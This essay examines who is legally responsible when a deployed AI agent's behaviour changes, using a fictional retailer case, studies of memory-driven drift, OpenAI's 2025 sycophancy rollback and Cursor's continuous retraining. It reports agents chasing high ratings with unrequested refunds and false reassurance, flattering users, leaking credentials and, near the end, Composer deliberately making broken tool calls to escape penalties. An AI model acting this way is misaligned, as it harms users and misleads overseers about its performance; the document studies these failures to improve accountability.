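# Who is responsible when a deployed AI agent changes its behavior: the vendor or the deployer

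## How a deployed agent changes and who is involved

An AI agent is software, built on a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps with little human supervision. It can look things up, write to databases, send messages and make payments. Companies use agents for customer service, programming and office work, and they normally test an agent before accepting it. Some months later, the agent may show a *behavioral change*, a lasting difference in how it acts on the same kind of task. At least two firms are usually involved, the vendor that supplied the agent and the deployer that put it to use. Statutes, court rulings and contracts differ on which of them is responsible for the change.

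A hypothetical retailer of household appliances runs a customer-service agent that it bought from a software firm. The firm built the agent on a model that another company trains and supplies over the internet. The agent answers questions and can issue refunds on its own. After each conversation, the customer leaves a rating, and the agent saves a note of what it did and the rating. When a similar case comes in, the software fetches the old notes and adds them to the text that the model processes before it replies.

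Customers tend to leave high ratings when they get money back or hear that nothing is wrong. Over twelve weeks, the agent's memory comes to link refunds and reassurance with high ratings, and the agent gives away €400,000 in refunds that nobody requested. During the same period, a customer reports an overheating appliance. The agent reassures her, she keeps using the appliance, and it burns her. The model, code and written instructions are still the ones the retailer accepted at the start. The refund part of this story follows a simulation in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao et al., 2025), but the burn, the €400,000 and the twelve weeks are fictional.

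### The parties

The company that trains the model is the *model vendor*. The software firm that built the agent and sold it is the *system vendor*, and "vendor" alone covers both. The retailer is the *deployer*. The burned customer is an injured third party: she has no contract with either vendor and probably did not know that they existed. (The appliance's maker may owe her something too, but she would have that claim if a human had answered her message.)

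One firm can fill two of these roles, and sometimes nobody fills a role. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up their own agents with OpenClaw, a free open-source framework, and connected them to models from Anthropic and Moonshot. They had no system vendor because nobody had sold them an agent.

Authors also use different names for these parties, which causes confusion. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) follows the EU's AI Act and distinguishes model providers, system providers and deployers, which matches the division used for the retailer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts a model for a purpose and "user" for the firm that uses the result, so the software firm is the deployer and the retailer is the user.

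Knowledge is divided among the firms as unevenly as the work. The model vendor knows the model's weaknesses but has little idea how a shop in another country uses it. The retailer knows its customers and products but may never have heard of those weaknesses. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why knowledge of a risk isn't passed down the chain: firms keep it confidential, they don't know they have created the risk, or the risk arises only when several firms' work is combined. The retailer's problem is mostly the third. A memory that stores ratings is harmless in many settings, customer ratings are an ordinary management tool, and buyers want a model that uses the notes it is given. In combination, these led the agent to give away refunds.

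### Five routes of change

**A new model version.** Model vendors often let customers call a model by a general name, and they can point that name at a newer version without telling anyone. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, compared two rounds of tests on ChatGPT-5, about two months apart, under the same model name. The balance of harmful and helpful behavior had reversed. The older ChatGPT-4o, in the same comparison, had stayed roughly where it was, which makes it less likely that a difference in testing produced the reversal. For a bank, as Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, point out, this means that a model which passed full validation yesterday may be running on different weights today, though nobody at the bank changed anything. (Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.)

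**Retraining on user data.** A vendor can also train the model further on users' conversations, ratings and corrections. This changes the model's weights, so one retailer's agent could change because of another retailer's customers. Retraining may also affect behavior unrelated to the training data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) collects several cases. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code and found that it gave hostile answers to unrelated questions. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safety training. These results give vendors a reason to test after retraining, but they come from deliberate experiments and are poor evidence of how often live retraining goes wrong.

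**The agent's learned state** is everything it has acquired in use that shapes what it does later: memories, notes, tools it wrote for itself, changed workflows and, in some designs, updated weights. The retailer's agent changed this way. Only its notes were different, but that was enough, because a model given different text will act differently. The OpenClaw agents that Shapira and colleagues studied could rewrite their own operating instructions as well as their memory files.

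Memory can also go wrong without any bad input. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent that summarizes its notes, then summarizes the summaries, loses detail each time and can turn a mild preference into a strong one. For example, after a few rounds, "Refunded a parcel that was nine days late, customer pleased" can become "refunds please customers".

**Reconfiguration by the deployer.** The retailer could rewrite the agent's instructions, connect a new tool, raise the refund limit or train the model on its own records. These changes often go unnoticed inside the firm, even though they are deliberate and responsibility for them looks easy to assign. Narayanan and Nagaraj observe that editing a prompt can change an agent's purpose without triggering the review that a bank requires for a model change.

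Switching off a model's step-by-step reasoning can also change its behavior. Kaplan trained a model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. Its answers became harmful when reasoning was switched off, and more so as the share of bad advice grew. Businesses switch reasoning off to save time and money. A deployer that does so may expose a change that someone else's training made months before, and it is then hard to name one firm that caused it.

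An agent's behavior can change because its environment changes, even if the agent itself stays the same. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of a system that looks up answers in a collection of documents. When someone updates the documents, the system's behavior can change with no visible change to the code. For instance, if a supplier sends the retailer a new product manual that leaves out the warning about overheating, the agent might stop passing that warning on.

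The table gives the usual position for an agent that runs on the vendors' servers. A contract can improve the deployer's position, for instance by giving it access to the agent's memory.

| Route | Who starts the change | Who can see it | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Model vendor | The model vendor directly; the system vendor and deployer only through changed behavior, unless the model vendor announces it | The model vendor; the other firms only while the old version remains on offer |
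| Retraining on user data | The vendor that retrains, using material from deployers and their customers | That vendor; deployers see only the results | That vendor, if it kept the earlier weights |
| Learned state | No one by a deliberate act; the agent's normal work, within a memory design that the system vendor chose | Whoever can read the memory, usually the system vendor; the deployer sees the results | Whoever holds an earlier copy of the memory and can restore it |
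| Reconfiguration | Deployer | Deployer; the system vendor if it keeps logs of settings | Deployer, if it recorded the old settings |
| Changed environment | Customers, suppliers, other software, or another department of the deployer | The deployer, if it watches its data and its results | Often no one; the deployer can restrict or adapt the agent |

The retailer's agent changed through its learned state while its model stayed the same. *Version pinning*, a common protection that lets a customer stay on a named model version while the vendor releases newer ones, would therefore not have prevented the change. The retailer needed a *rollback*, a return to an earlier version of the agent that includes its memory, which is possible only if someone has been saving copies. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini and colleagues, 2026) argues for keeping dated snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and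 rules, and for continuously checking its behavior against the original assessment. However, restoring the memory from week one would also erase anything useful the agent had since learned about products and deliveries.

Someone would first have to notice the refunds, which average about €33,000 a week. A large retailer could easily miss that amount among ordinary returns. The system vendor can read the notes but has never seen the retailer's accounts, and the retailer may not have access to the notes.

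Once the retailer notices the change, it still has to work out which route the change took, since each route points to a different firm. It can't tell from the agent's name and version number. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about robots, describes how such labels become unreliable as the agent rewrites itself and the supplier swaps the model.

Before-and-after testing is less useful than one might hope, because models vary from one run to the next. In a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that Kaplan cites, the same version contradicted itself 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when the researchers repeated a question. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that database code from one model passed every test one day and failed a security test the next, and suggests that the vendor had silently changed its infrastructure. That may be right, but ordinary variation could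 also explain a single failure.

### Three senses of responsibility

"Who is responsible?" can mean who has duties to a regulator, who owes a victim compensation, or how firms divide the costs between themselves. People switch between these questions without noticing, though the answers can differ for a single event.

A firm's duties to a regulator apply whether or not anyone gets hurt. A regulator can order a firm to fix or withdraw a system, and can fine it. Regulators have shown little patience with the excuse that the machine did it. Reed and colleagues recount how the Dutch tax authority's automated scoring marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected frauds. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument because an organization that deploys such a system and uses its output takes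 on responsibility for it.

A fine, however, does not compensate the victim. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the AI Act gives individuals no right to sue under it, so an injured person must sue under another law. The burned customer might sue the software firm as the maker of a defective product under *strict liability*, which requires the maker to compensate her for harm from the product even if she can't prove carelessness. She might also sue the retailer for failing to supervise its agent. Whether she would win depends on the country and, in some places, on who made the change, a question that involves the legal idea of a *substantial modification*.

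The firms then divide the cost, mainly according to their contract. The contract may contain an *indemnity*, a promise by one firm to cover the other's losses from specified claims. It may also contain a *liability cap*, a limit on what one firm can owe the other. A firm that has paid the victim may also have *recourse*, a right to recover some or all of the money from another firm that shares responsibility.

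The three answers could easily differ for the burn. Most of the AI Act's duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, and an ordinary shop's service agent may well not be one, so perhaps no firm has breached a duty under the Act. A court might still order the software firm to compensate the customer. If the retailer had signed an indemnity for claims arising from its use of the agent, the retailer would end up paying.

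The refunds are different again because the customers who received them lost nothing. With no outside victim, a regulator may have no reason to get involved. The retailer lost €400,000 of its own money, and its only real question is whether it can recover any of that from the software firm.

### The responsibility gap

Philosophers discussed this problem well before language models, and one influential answer was that nobody could fairly be held responsible. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias assumes that people are responsible only for what they control. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine hands over control through the operating manual, which sets out how the machine will behave. The operator is then responsible for the results as long as the machine performs to specification, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. This arrangement fails when a machine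 keeps learning in use. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the elevator had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias argues that control has passed from the manufacturer to the environment in which the machine learns, and that it is unjust to blame someone who lacked control. The argument treats moral and legal responsibility together, which is a weakness when money is at stake, since strict liability does not depend on fault. Matthias also concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning.

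*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) places later writers on a range from "fatalists", who think nothing can close the gap, to "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope with it. For a commercial agent, Matthias's footnote seems a better guide than the main argument. Nobody foresaw the reassurance that led to the burn, but the software firm chose to let the agent learn from ratings, and the retailer chose to let it issue refunds without a human check. Several firms each held only part of the control, which Gardhouse and colleagues call the "many-hands problem". Ordinary people seem to see such cases similarly. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which adding a developer to a story about harm from an AI barely changed how participants judged the AI but lowered their ratings of the human user. The participants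 were dividing responsibility among the humans, which is also appropriate in the retailer's case. Reed and colleagues would have regulators divide it according to what each firm contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. By that measure, the model vendor would bear the smallest share, because it had no say over what went into the notes and could not delete them.

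## Experiments on agents that learn from their own work

To divide responsibility by contribution, someone has to find out what changed the agent. A business will struggle to do this from its ordinary records, because its customers, products and software change at the same time as the agent's memory. Researchers can do it more easily by copying an agent, altering one part and comparing the two versions. The retailer and the software firm would need similar tests to settle a dispute over the €400,000.

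### How learning changes an agent

*Your Agent May Misevolve* treats an agent as four parts that can change: the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow (the sequence of steps the agent follows). The symbol θ stands for all four together. When the agent finishes a task, it leaves a record τ of what it saw and did, and it gets some feedback r, such as a customer's rating. An update function f turns these into the next version of the agent:

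θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

The next task starts from θ′. In the retailer's case, f only saves a note and a rating. The software firm wrote f and the customers supply r, but nobody wrote the agent as it exists after twelve weeks.

The paper's best-known result concerns SE-Agent, a coding agent running on a large model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent went through 50 ordinary software problems, none containing anything malicious, three times and saved the strategies that had worked. The researchers then made 160 different requests for malicious code, with and without the saved strategies. The agent refused 159 requests (99.4%) without the strategies and 87 (54.4%) with them, and successful attacks rose from 1 to 33.

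The researchers suspect that agents rely too heavily on past experience. When they told this agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself, refusals recovered to 66.9%. This supports the explanation, but most of the fall remained. The version with memory also had a much longer prompt, which encouraged the agent to learn from earlier successes. Without a comparison using the same amount of irrelevant text, it's hard to say how much of the fall came from the strategies themselves.

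A second experiment is closer to the retailer's problem. The researchers tested seven models on 40 cases they wrote from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent six past experiences, three successes and three failures, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, the leading models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did what had earned good feedback before, at the expense of the user or the business. One medical agent reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. GPT-5 did best and Gemini 2.5 Pro worst.

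Without the past experiences, no model made this kind of mistake in any case. This is the study's most useful result for attribution, because the models and requests were the same with and without them. It is weak evidence of how often real memories lead to such mistakes, since the researchers wrote these by hand. The instructions also encouraged the mistake, because the service agent's prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90 and showed how often each action had succeeded. A system vendor normally writes such instructions, so the result is evidence about the vendor's design as well as about memory.

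In the simulation behind the retailer's refunds, an agent built up its own memory over 100 rounds of customer service, with the model Qwen2.5-72B playing both the agent and the customers. The researchers gave the agent ten test queries after every tenth round. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, which started the habit of granting such refunds. Ten queries and one model are weak evidence, and simulated customers can be odd. In one sales scenario, the paper's evaluator prompt allows a high score only if the agent lies about the product. Still, if real agents can change this abruptly, the retailer could review its agent in week six, find nothing wrong and have a serious problem by week seven.

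Changes to the model, tools and workflow also made agents less safe. Models that trained themselves on their own exercises gradually became less safe. Agents that wrote a tool for a harmless task and reused it for a riskier one acted unsafely in an average of 65.5% of cases across eight models. After an optimizer tuned a workflow for coding accuracy, its refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The workflow only generated three answers and combined them, so a reviewer who read it would probably have approved it. But the combining step favored detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a malicious request tends to be the most harmful.

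### Separating memory from the environment

A weekly rise in the retailer's unjustified refunds doesn't by itself show that the agent has changed. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The messages dated from January 2000 to August 2001. The agent's safety violations accumulated, but so did those of a version with no memory. As Enron neared collapse, email volume surged and the subjects became more sensitive, so any agent had more chances to go wrong. Similarly, a bad batch of kettles could raise the retailer's count of unjustified refunds even if the agent hadn't changed.

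Their solution was to hold the test questions still and vary only the memory:

1. They saved a copy of the agent's memory after every 200 interactions.
2. They put the same 40 test messages to each copy and did not let the agent save anything from the test.
3. They ran each message again with no memory.
4. They blamed memory for a violation only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the reply without it was safe, and they could trace the unsafe content to something in the memory.

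This gives, for each memory copy, the share of the 40 messages that led to a violation caused by memory. The model and messages never change, so if the share rises steadily from one copy to the next, the growing memory is the likely reason.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues applied this to eight memory designs, using the Enron mail and two invented offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, with about 4,000 messages each. In the invented offices, designs that searched widely through old material had rates of about 0.3 to 0.5. A short-term memory that favored recent messages stayed at around 0.1 to 0.2 however long the agent ran. Designs that summarized their contents also tended to do worse. In one example, the agent had seen that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance and another £25,000, and its memory summarized these amounts as a range for European staff. The agent then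 told a third employee that she would get £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither email.

The same history therefore produced quite different risks depending on the memory design, which the system vendor usually chooses. The upward trend mostly remained when the messages were shuffled, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than its order. The refund simulation showed a sudden collapse instead, but it involved a different kind of failure. An agent can leak a fact from any of thousands of old messages, whereas a single well-rated refund may be enough to start a habit.

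The rates are too high to use as estimates for a real office. The researchers chose test messages that had already caused at least one memory design to fail in a pilot, and they used another language model to judge the replies. When a human checked 855 pairs of replies, the judge had attributed a failure to memory in 161 of them, and the human agreed in only 81. Al-Tawaha and colleagues accept that their rates are an upper bound but argue that the judge's errors can't create an upward trend, because they don't depend on how much the agent has stored. That may not hold, because the judge wrongly flagged 112 safe replies written with memory and only 35 written without it. If memory makes the judge more likely to flag safe replies, more memory might increase that effect.

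Their other experiment avoids this problem because it needs no judge. They planted unique fake credentials in the files of agents running on OpenClaw and a similar platform, SecLaw, and searched the output for them. Each of the 20 tasks involved a note the agent had written about how to do a job, and following the note carelessly would expose a credential. The researchers surrounded the note with up to 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of harmless, unrelated developer notes. In all seven combinations of model and platform they tested, leaks became more common as the memory grew. The increase was smallest for Claude Opus 4.6 and largest for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. With a full memory, GPT-5.4 leaked credentials in 10% of tasks on OpenClaw and 30% on SecLaw. Neither the company that trained the model nor the developer of the platform could have predicted that difference by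 testing only its own part.

The team also built a monitor that estimates the risk before the agent writes its reply. It compares the request with the notes the agent has just retrieved and looks for warning signs, such as a note about a different person with a similar problem. It caught 97.0% of the violations caused by memory in the medical data and 98.4% in the registrar data. Its F1 scores, which combine the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are correct, were much lower, at 0.692 and 0.573. These scores imply that roughly half the alarms in the medical data and six in ten in the registrar data were false. A language-model judge identified the violations, so some of the monitor's apparent errors may be the judge's. A monitor like this could still be practical if an alarm merely made the agent answer again without its memory. On a hosted service, the system vendor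 would have to run it.

### When a rollback leaves the memory behind

Once the retailer notices the refunds, it would probably start by fixing the instructions. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether that kind of repair works. The agent began with a description of itself as careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that favored quick, decisive advice, then had the agent build up memories from users who said they wanted speed and few caveats. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories.

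A larger model, GPT-4.1, judged the answers that the tested model, GPT-4.1-mini, gave to five workplace problems, such as whether to install a security patch when information was incomplete. One score, from 1 to 7, measured how strongly the answers showed the quick, decisive style.

| Condition | Self-description | Memories | Decisive style | Match with current description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
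| Control | Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit only | Edited | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | Edited | Kept | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Reverted | Original | Kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The edit and the memories together moved the style score from 2.0 to 7.0, a shift of 5.0 points. After the original description came back, the score was still 5.4, or 3.4 points above where it started. The ratio of what remained to the whole shift is:

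(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 3.4 / 5.0 = 0.68

So about two-thirds of the shift survived. The same calculation on the judge's other scores gives 0.65 for a preference for action and 0.94 for both thoroughness and awareness of uncertainty, which suggests that the share that survives depends a good deal on the trait measured.

This is a small experiment with one model family, five tasks and a model as the judge. It also lacks a useful comparison in which the agent kept the original description throughout and heard the same users asking for speed. Some of the memories were close to instructions. For example, one user asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness. An agent that acts on such a request after its original description is restored may just be following its users' instructions, and might have done the same if the description had never been edited. Either way,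 the retailer's agent could keep making refunds because of its old notes after its prompt was corrected.

Tallam ran a second pilot with GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using ten tasks and no judge. It used numerical representations of the text to measure how far each answer's meaning had moved from the original agent's answer. The ratios were 0.78 and 0.80. These are weaker confirmation than they appear, because the memory was a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers unrelated to the tasks, and almost any extra text may shift a model's answers somewhat. With GPT-4o-mini, the restored agent was about as far from the original as an agent with the edited description and no memory. Tallam says the pilot can't distinguish a lasting effect of memory from a general reaction to a changed prompt.

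Neither experiment tested a full rollback, which would restore both the description and the memory. Tallam points out that this test would have been almost trivial in this setup, because the model would receive exactly the same text as the original agent and so would behave the same way, apart from randomness. If only text outside the model has changed, a firm that kept copies of all that text can restore the agent, provided that the model vendor still offers the same model.

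It is hard to know what "all of the text" includes. A bad note can be carried into a summary, a tool or a workflow rule, and deleting the original note leaves those in place. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found little research on repairing material derived from bad notes or on testing agents after they start learning again. They observe that one successful attempt proves an attack works, while proving a recovery requires checking the places where the bad influence might return. If the retailer deletes the bad notes and refunds stop for a week, it still doesn't know whether it has removed the cause.

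### Newer models

Several of the models in these studies are now old, and better ones may have solved the problem. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models on a benchmark that measures whether long-running agents still give correct answers after many sessions. The results are therefore evidence about reliability, and only indirectly about safety. The table gives the share of factual questions that agents answered correctly after 50 sessions.

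| Memory design | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6-luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole history in the prompt | 8% | 94% | 97% |
| Search over saved conversations | 58% | 62% | 69% |
| Notes that the model manages itself | 19% | 87% | 92% |
| Memory that the model repeatedly condenses | 7% | 2% | 8% |

Better models almost eliminated the problem in two of the designs but barely helped in the others, because even a capable model can't use a fact that the search doesn't return. The failures were also hard to spot. When searches began to miss facts, GPT-4o-mini rarely responded that it didn't know and increasingly gave a value belonging to someone else.

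Zhu and colleagues also tested what happens when a new model takes over an existing memory. At session 30 they replaced the model that maintained the memory, left the model that answered questions unchanged, and compared the result with an otherwise identical run that kept the original model. Memories that kept the original conversations hardly changed. But when Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a condensed memory from Haiku 4.5, the agent lost an additional 64 percentage points of the facts it had stored. The newer model is better in most respects, but it condensed more aggressively. The finding comes from only twelve simulated histories, and swaps between other models often did little harm.

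Responsibility would be hard to assign in such a case. The model vendor released a better model, the system vendor chose a memory that rewrites itself, and the damage appeared in the learned state. Going back to the older model would not recover the facts that the newer one had discarded, so the retailer would also need a copy of the memory from before the switch. Unlike in the refund case, version pinning would have prevented the loss.

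Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the most recent models in the experiments on unsafe behavior, still leaked more credentials as their memories grew. Stronger models will probably reduce such failures, but the reliability results give less reason to expect that a better model will make up for a poor memory design.

### Tracing a change to its cause

The firms could combine these methods to investigate the retailer's agent. They would first write a fixed set of test conversations, including some in which customers ask about a delivery without wanting a refund and others in which customers report an overheating appliance. They would run each test several times, since a model's answers vary from run to run, on a copy of the agent that can't make real payments or save new notes.

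They would then change one part at a time. If the agent gives unrequested refunds with its week-twelve memory but not with its week-one memory, and everything else is the same, the memory caused the change. They could test for a model change by running the old and new model versions with the same memory, and for a change in the environment by giving the week-twelve requests to the week-one agent. If the week-one agent gives just as many refunds, customers or products have changed and the agent may not have. Chen and colleagues also separate the agent from its environment in their formal description, where files, messages and user requests belong to the environment until the agent turns them into something it will reuse.

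After identifying memory as the cause, the firms could test the weekly copies to find when the behavior began, then remove suspicious notes from the first bad copy and test it again. When the agent forgets something, a method from Zhu and colleagues can narrow down the cause further. They compare the agent's normal answers with its answers when it is given the right items from its own memory, and then with its answers when it is given the relevant parts of the original conversations. Improvement at the first step suggests that the agent's search failed, and further improvement at the second suggests a problem with what it saved. If the agent still gets the answer wrong with the original text, the model is misusing the information. In the burned customer's case, this could show whether the agent had lost an overheating warning or had the warning and ignored it. The researchers describe the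 method as a diagnosis that suggests where to make repairs, and don't claim that it divides the causes exactly.

| Comparison | What it tests | Records it needs | Who usually has them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old and current memory, same model and settings | Learned state | Dated copies of memory, tools and workflows | System vendor; the deployer if it runs the agent itself |
| Old and new model, same memory and settings | Model change | The exact model version behind each reply, and access to the old version | System vendor for the log, model vendor for the old model |
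| Old and new settings, same model and memory | Reconfiguration | A history of instructions, tools and limits | Whichever firm changes the settings |
| Old and recent requests, same agent | Environment | Past requests, documents and responses from connected software | System vendor for conversations, deployer for product and sales data |

The system vendor of a hosted agent has most of what an investigation needs, but it may also be the firm with the most to lose from one. A retailer that runs the agent on its own machines can investigate more easily. OpenClaw, for example, keeps its memory in plain text files that anyone with access to the computer can copy. But once the model vendor retires or retrains a model, nobody else can rerun the old one unless its weights are public.

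*Your Agent May Misevolve* includes a checklist that would cover much of this: a permanent log of every change the agent makes to itself, saved versions with the safe ones marked, tests before a change goes live, and a rollback procedure that someone has tried. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* goes further, proposing a consistency check on each new memory before the agent adopts it, but it has no experimental results for this design. All of these measures cost money, and the firm that can keep the saved versions may not be the one that suffers the loss if they are missing.

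Even complete records may not show that a single firm was responsible. In the 40 hand-written cases, removing the memories eliminated the bad behavior. Keeping them but telling the models to treat them only as reference reduced the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%, and the choice of model also made a difference. Because memory, instructions and model all contributed, an expert for the retailer could truthfully blame the software firm's instructions, while an expert for the software firm could truthfully blame the customers' ratings. A court could learn from the tests what would have happened if one part had been different, but it would still have to decide which firm should have changed that part.

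If nobody saved the memory from week one, the firms can still compare the current agent with one that has no memory. That would show that the notes matter now, but not when the behavior started or whether the agent was already too generous when the retailer accepted it.

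## ChatGPT's 2025 rollback and other vendor retraining from live use

A vendor that retrains its own model can investigate a change more easily than the retailer can, because it knows when it released the new version and usually still has the old one. OpenAI was in this position in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, a fault known as *sycophancy*. OpenAI was both the model vendor and the system vendor, and it withdrew the update within days.

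OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from April 29, 2025, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, from May 2, gave a longer and more complicated explanation. Outsiders can't check either account against the training records.

### What changed in the training

To update GPT-4o, OpenAI first trained it on examples of good responses and then used reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the model writes responses, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. How OpenAI weights the signals affects the model's behavior as much as which signals it uses.

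The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give them 5 and 9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the split is 60% to 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, even though the scores from each signal are the same.

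The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) attributed the sycophancy to excessive weight on thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI was less definite in its May account, where it called its findings an early assessment and said only that each change may have played a part. It added that users' saved memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

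### Warnings before the launch

Results from OpenAI's automated tests and A/B test generally looked good. The A/B test gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those for the old one. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discourages it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

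Some of the expert testers, employees who spend time talking to each new model, reported that the updated model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI trusted the favorable numbers over these impressions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that OpenAI had just added to training. If people reward flattery, a more flattering model will score better in both training and the test. The retailer would make the same mistake if it judged its agent by customer satisfaction.

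### The rollback day by day

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI starts releasing the update. |
| Friday, April 25 | The release is complete. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announces better "intelligence and personality". |
| Saturday and Sunday, April 26–27 | OpenAI monitors user feedback and internal signals. By Sunday it is clear that something is wrong, and late that night the company changes the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. |
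| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI begins a full return to the previous version, which takes about 24 hours. |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Altman announces that the rollback is complete for free users and should reach paying users later that day. OpenAI publishes its first account. |
| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI publishes its second account. |

Public complaints came quickly. The Decoder reported that by April 26 Altman had conceded that the model "glazes too much", slang for flattering people. New instructions could reduce the problem within hours but couldn't remove it. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out at the time that sycophancy acquired in training is stored in the model's weights.

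The rollback also removed any improvements from the update, and it may not have gone back far enough. In a post that Fortune quoted, Altman blamed "the last couple of" updates, but OpenAI restored the version immediately before the latest one. Paying customers, including businesses, got the repair after free users did.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testers' assessments and let some volunteers try updates early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. In its April 29 account, it also promised to let users choose among several default personalities.

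According to later entries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company withdrew a version of a smaller model, o4-mini, in June 2025, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had found an increase in flagged content. OpenAI listed known limitations for a voice update the same month, but none in the entries for two updates to GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026. Users can also now choose a style and tone.

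A clearer lapse came in January 2026, when OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a question after observing that users preferred faster answers. By mistake, it also shortened the "Extended" setting, which people choose because they want more thought. It restored that setting on February 4, 25 days after the cut, and explained the change in an entry dated the same day. Customers again had to wait for the vendor to fix a change based on user preferences.

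Release notes can't show whether OpenAI kept its most important promise, because a launch that the company cancels leaves no entry.

### Cursor's continuous retraining

OpenAI's update had a date and a clear predecessor, but Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, retrains its models so often that customers can hardly keep track of versions. It has done this with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, and Composer, an agent that carries out larger coding tasks.

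Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor records which suggestions users accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), explain the training with a simplified reward. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the user is at least 25% likely to accept it. The model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

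0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns to stay silent when it is less sure. The real reward also depends on factors such as the size of the suggestion. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and programmers benefited mainly from having fewer bad suggestions to ignore.

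Cursor's method requires frequent releases because each update must be calculated from data produced by the version being adjusted. The company therefore has to release each new version to users before it can train the next. For Tab, one round took 1.5 to 2 hours. A customer who stayed on an old version would stop supplying the necessary data, which gives the vendor a reason not to offer that choice.

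The interval for Composer is about five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) that Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs automated tests and releases the new version if they show no significant regression. In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. These are modest gains from one comparison, and the post gives no margins of error.

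Composer also learned to game its reward, in two ways:

- **Broken tool calls.** Cursor originally discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader. Composer learned to make such requests deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the penalty. Cursor began counting them as failures.
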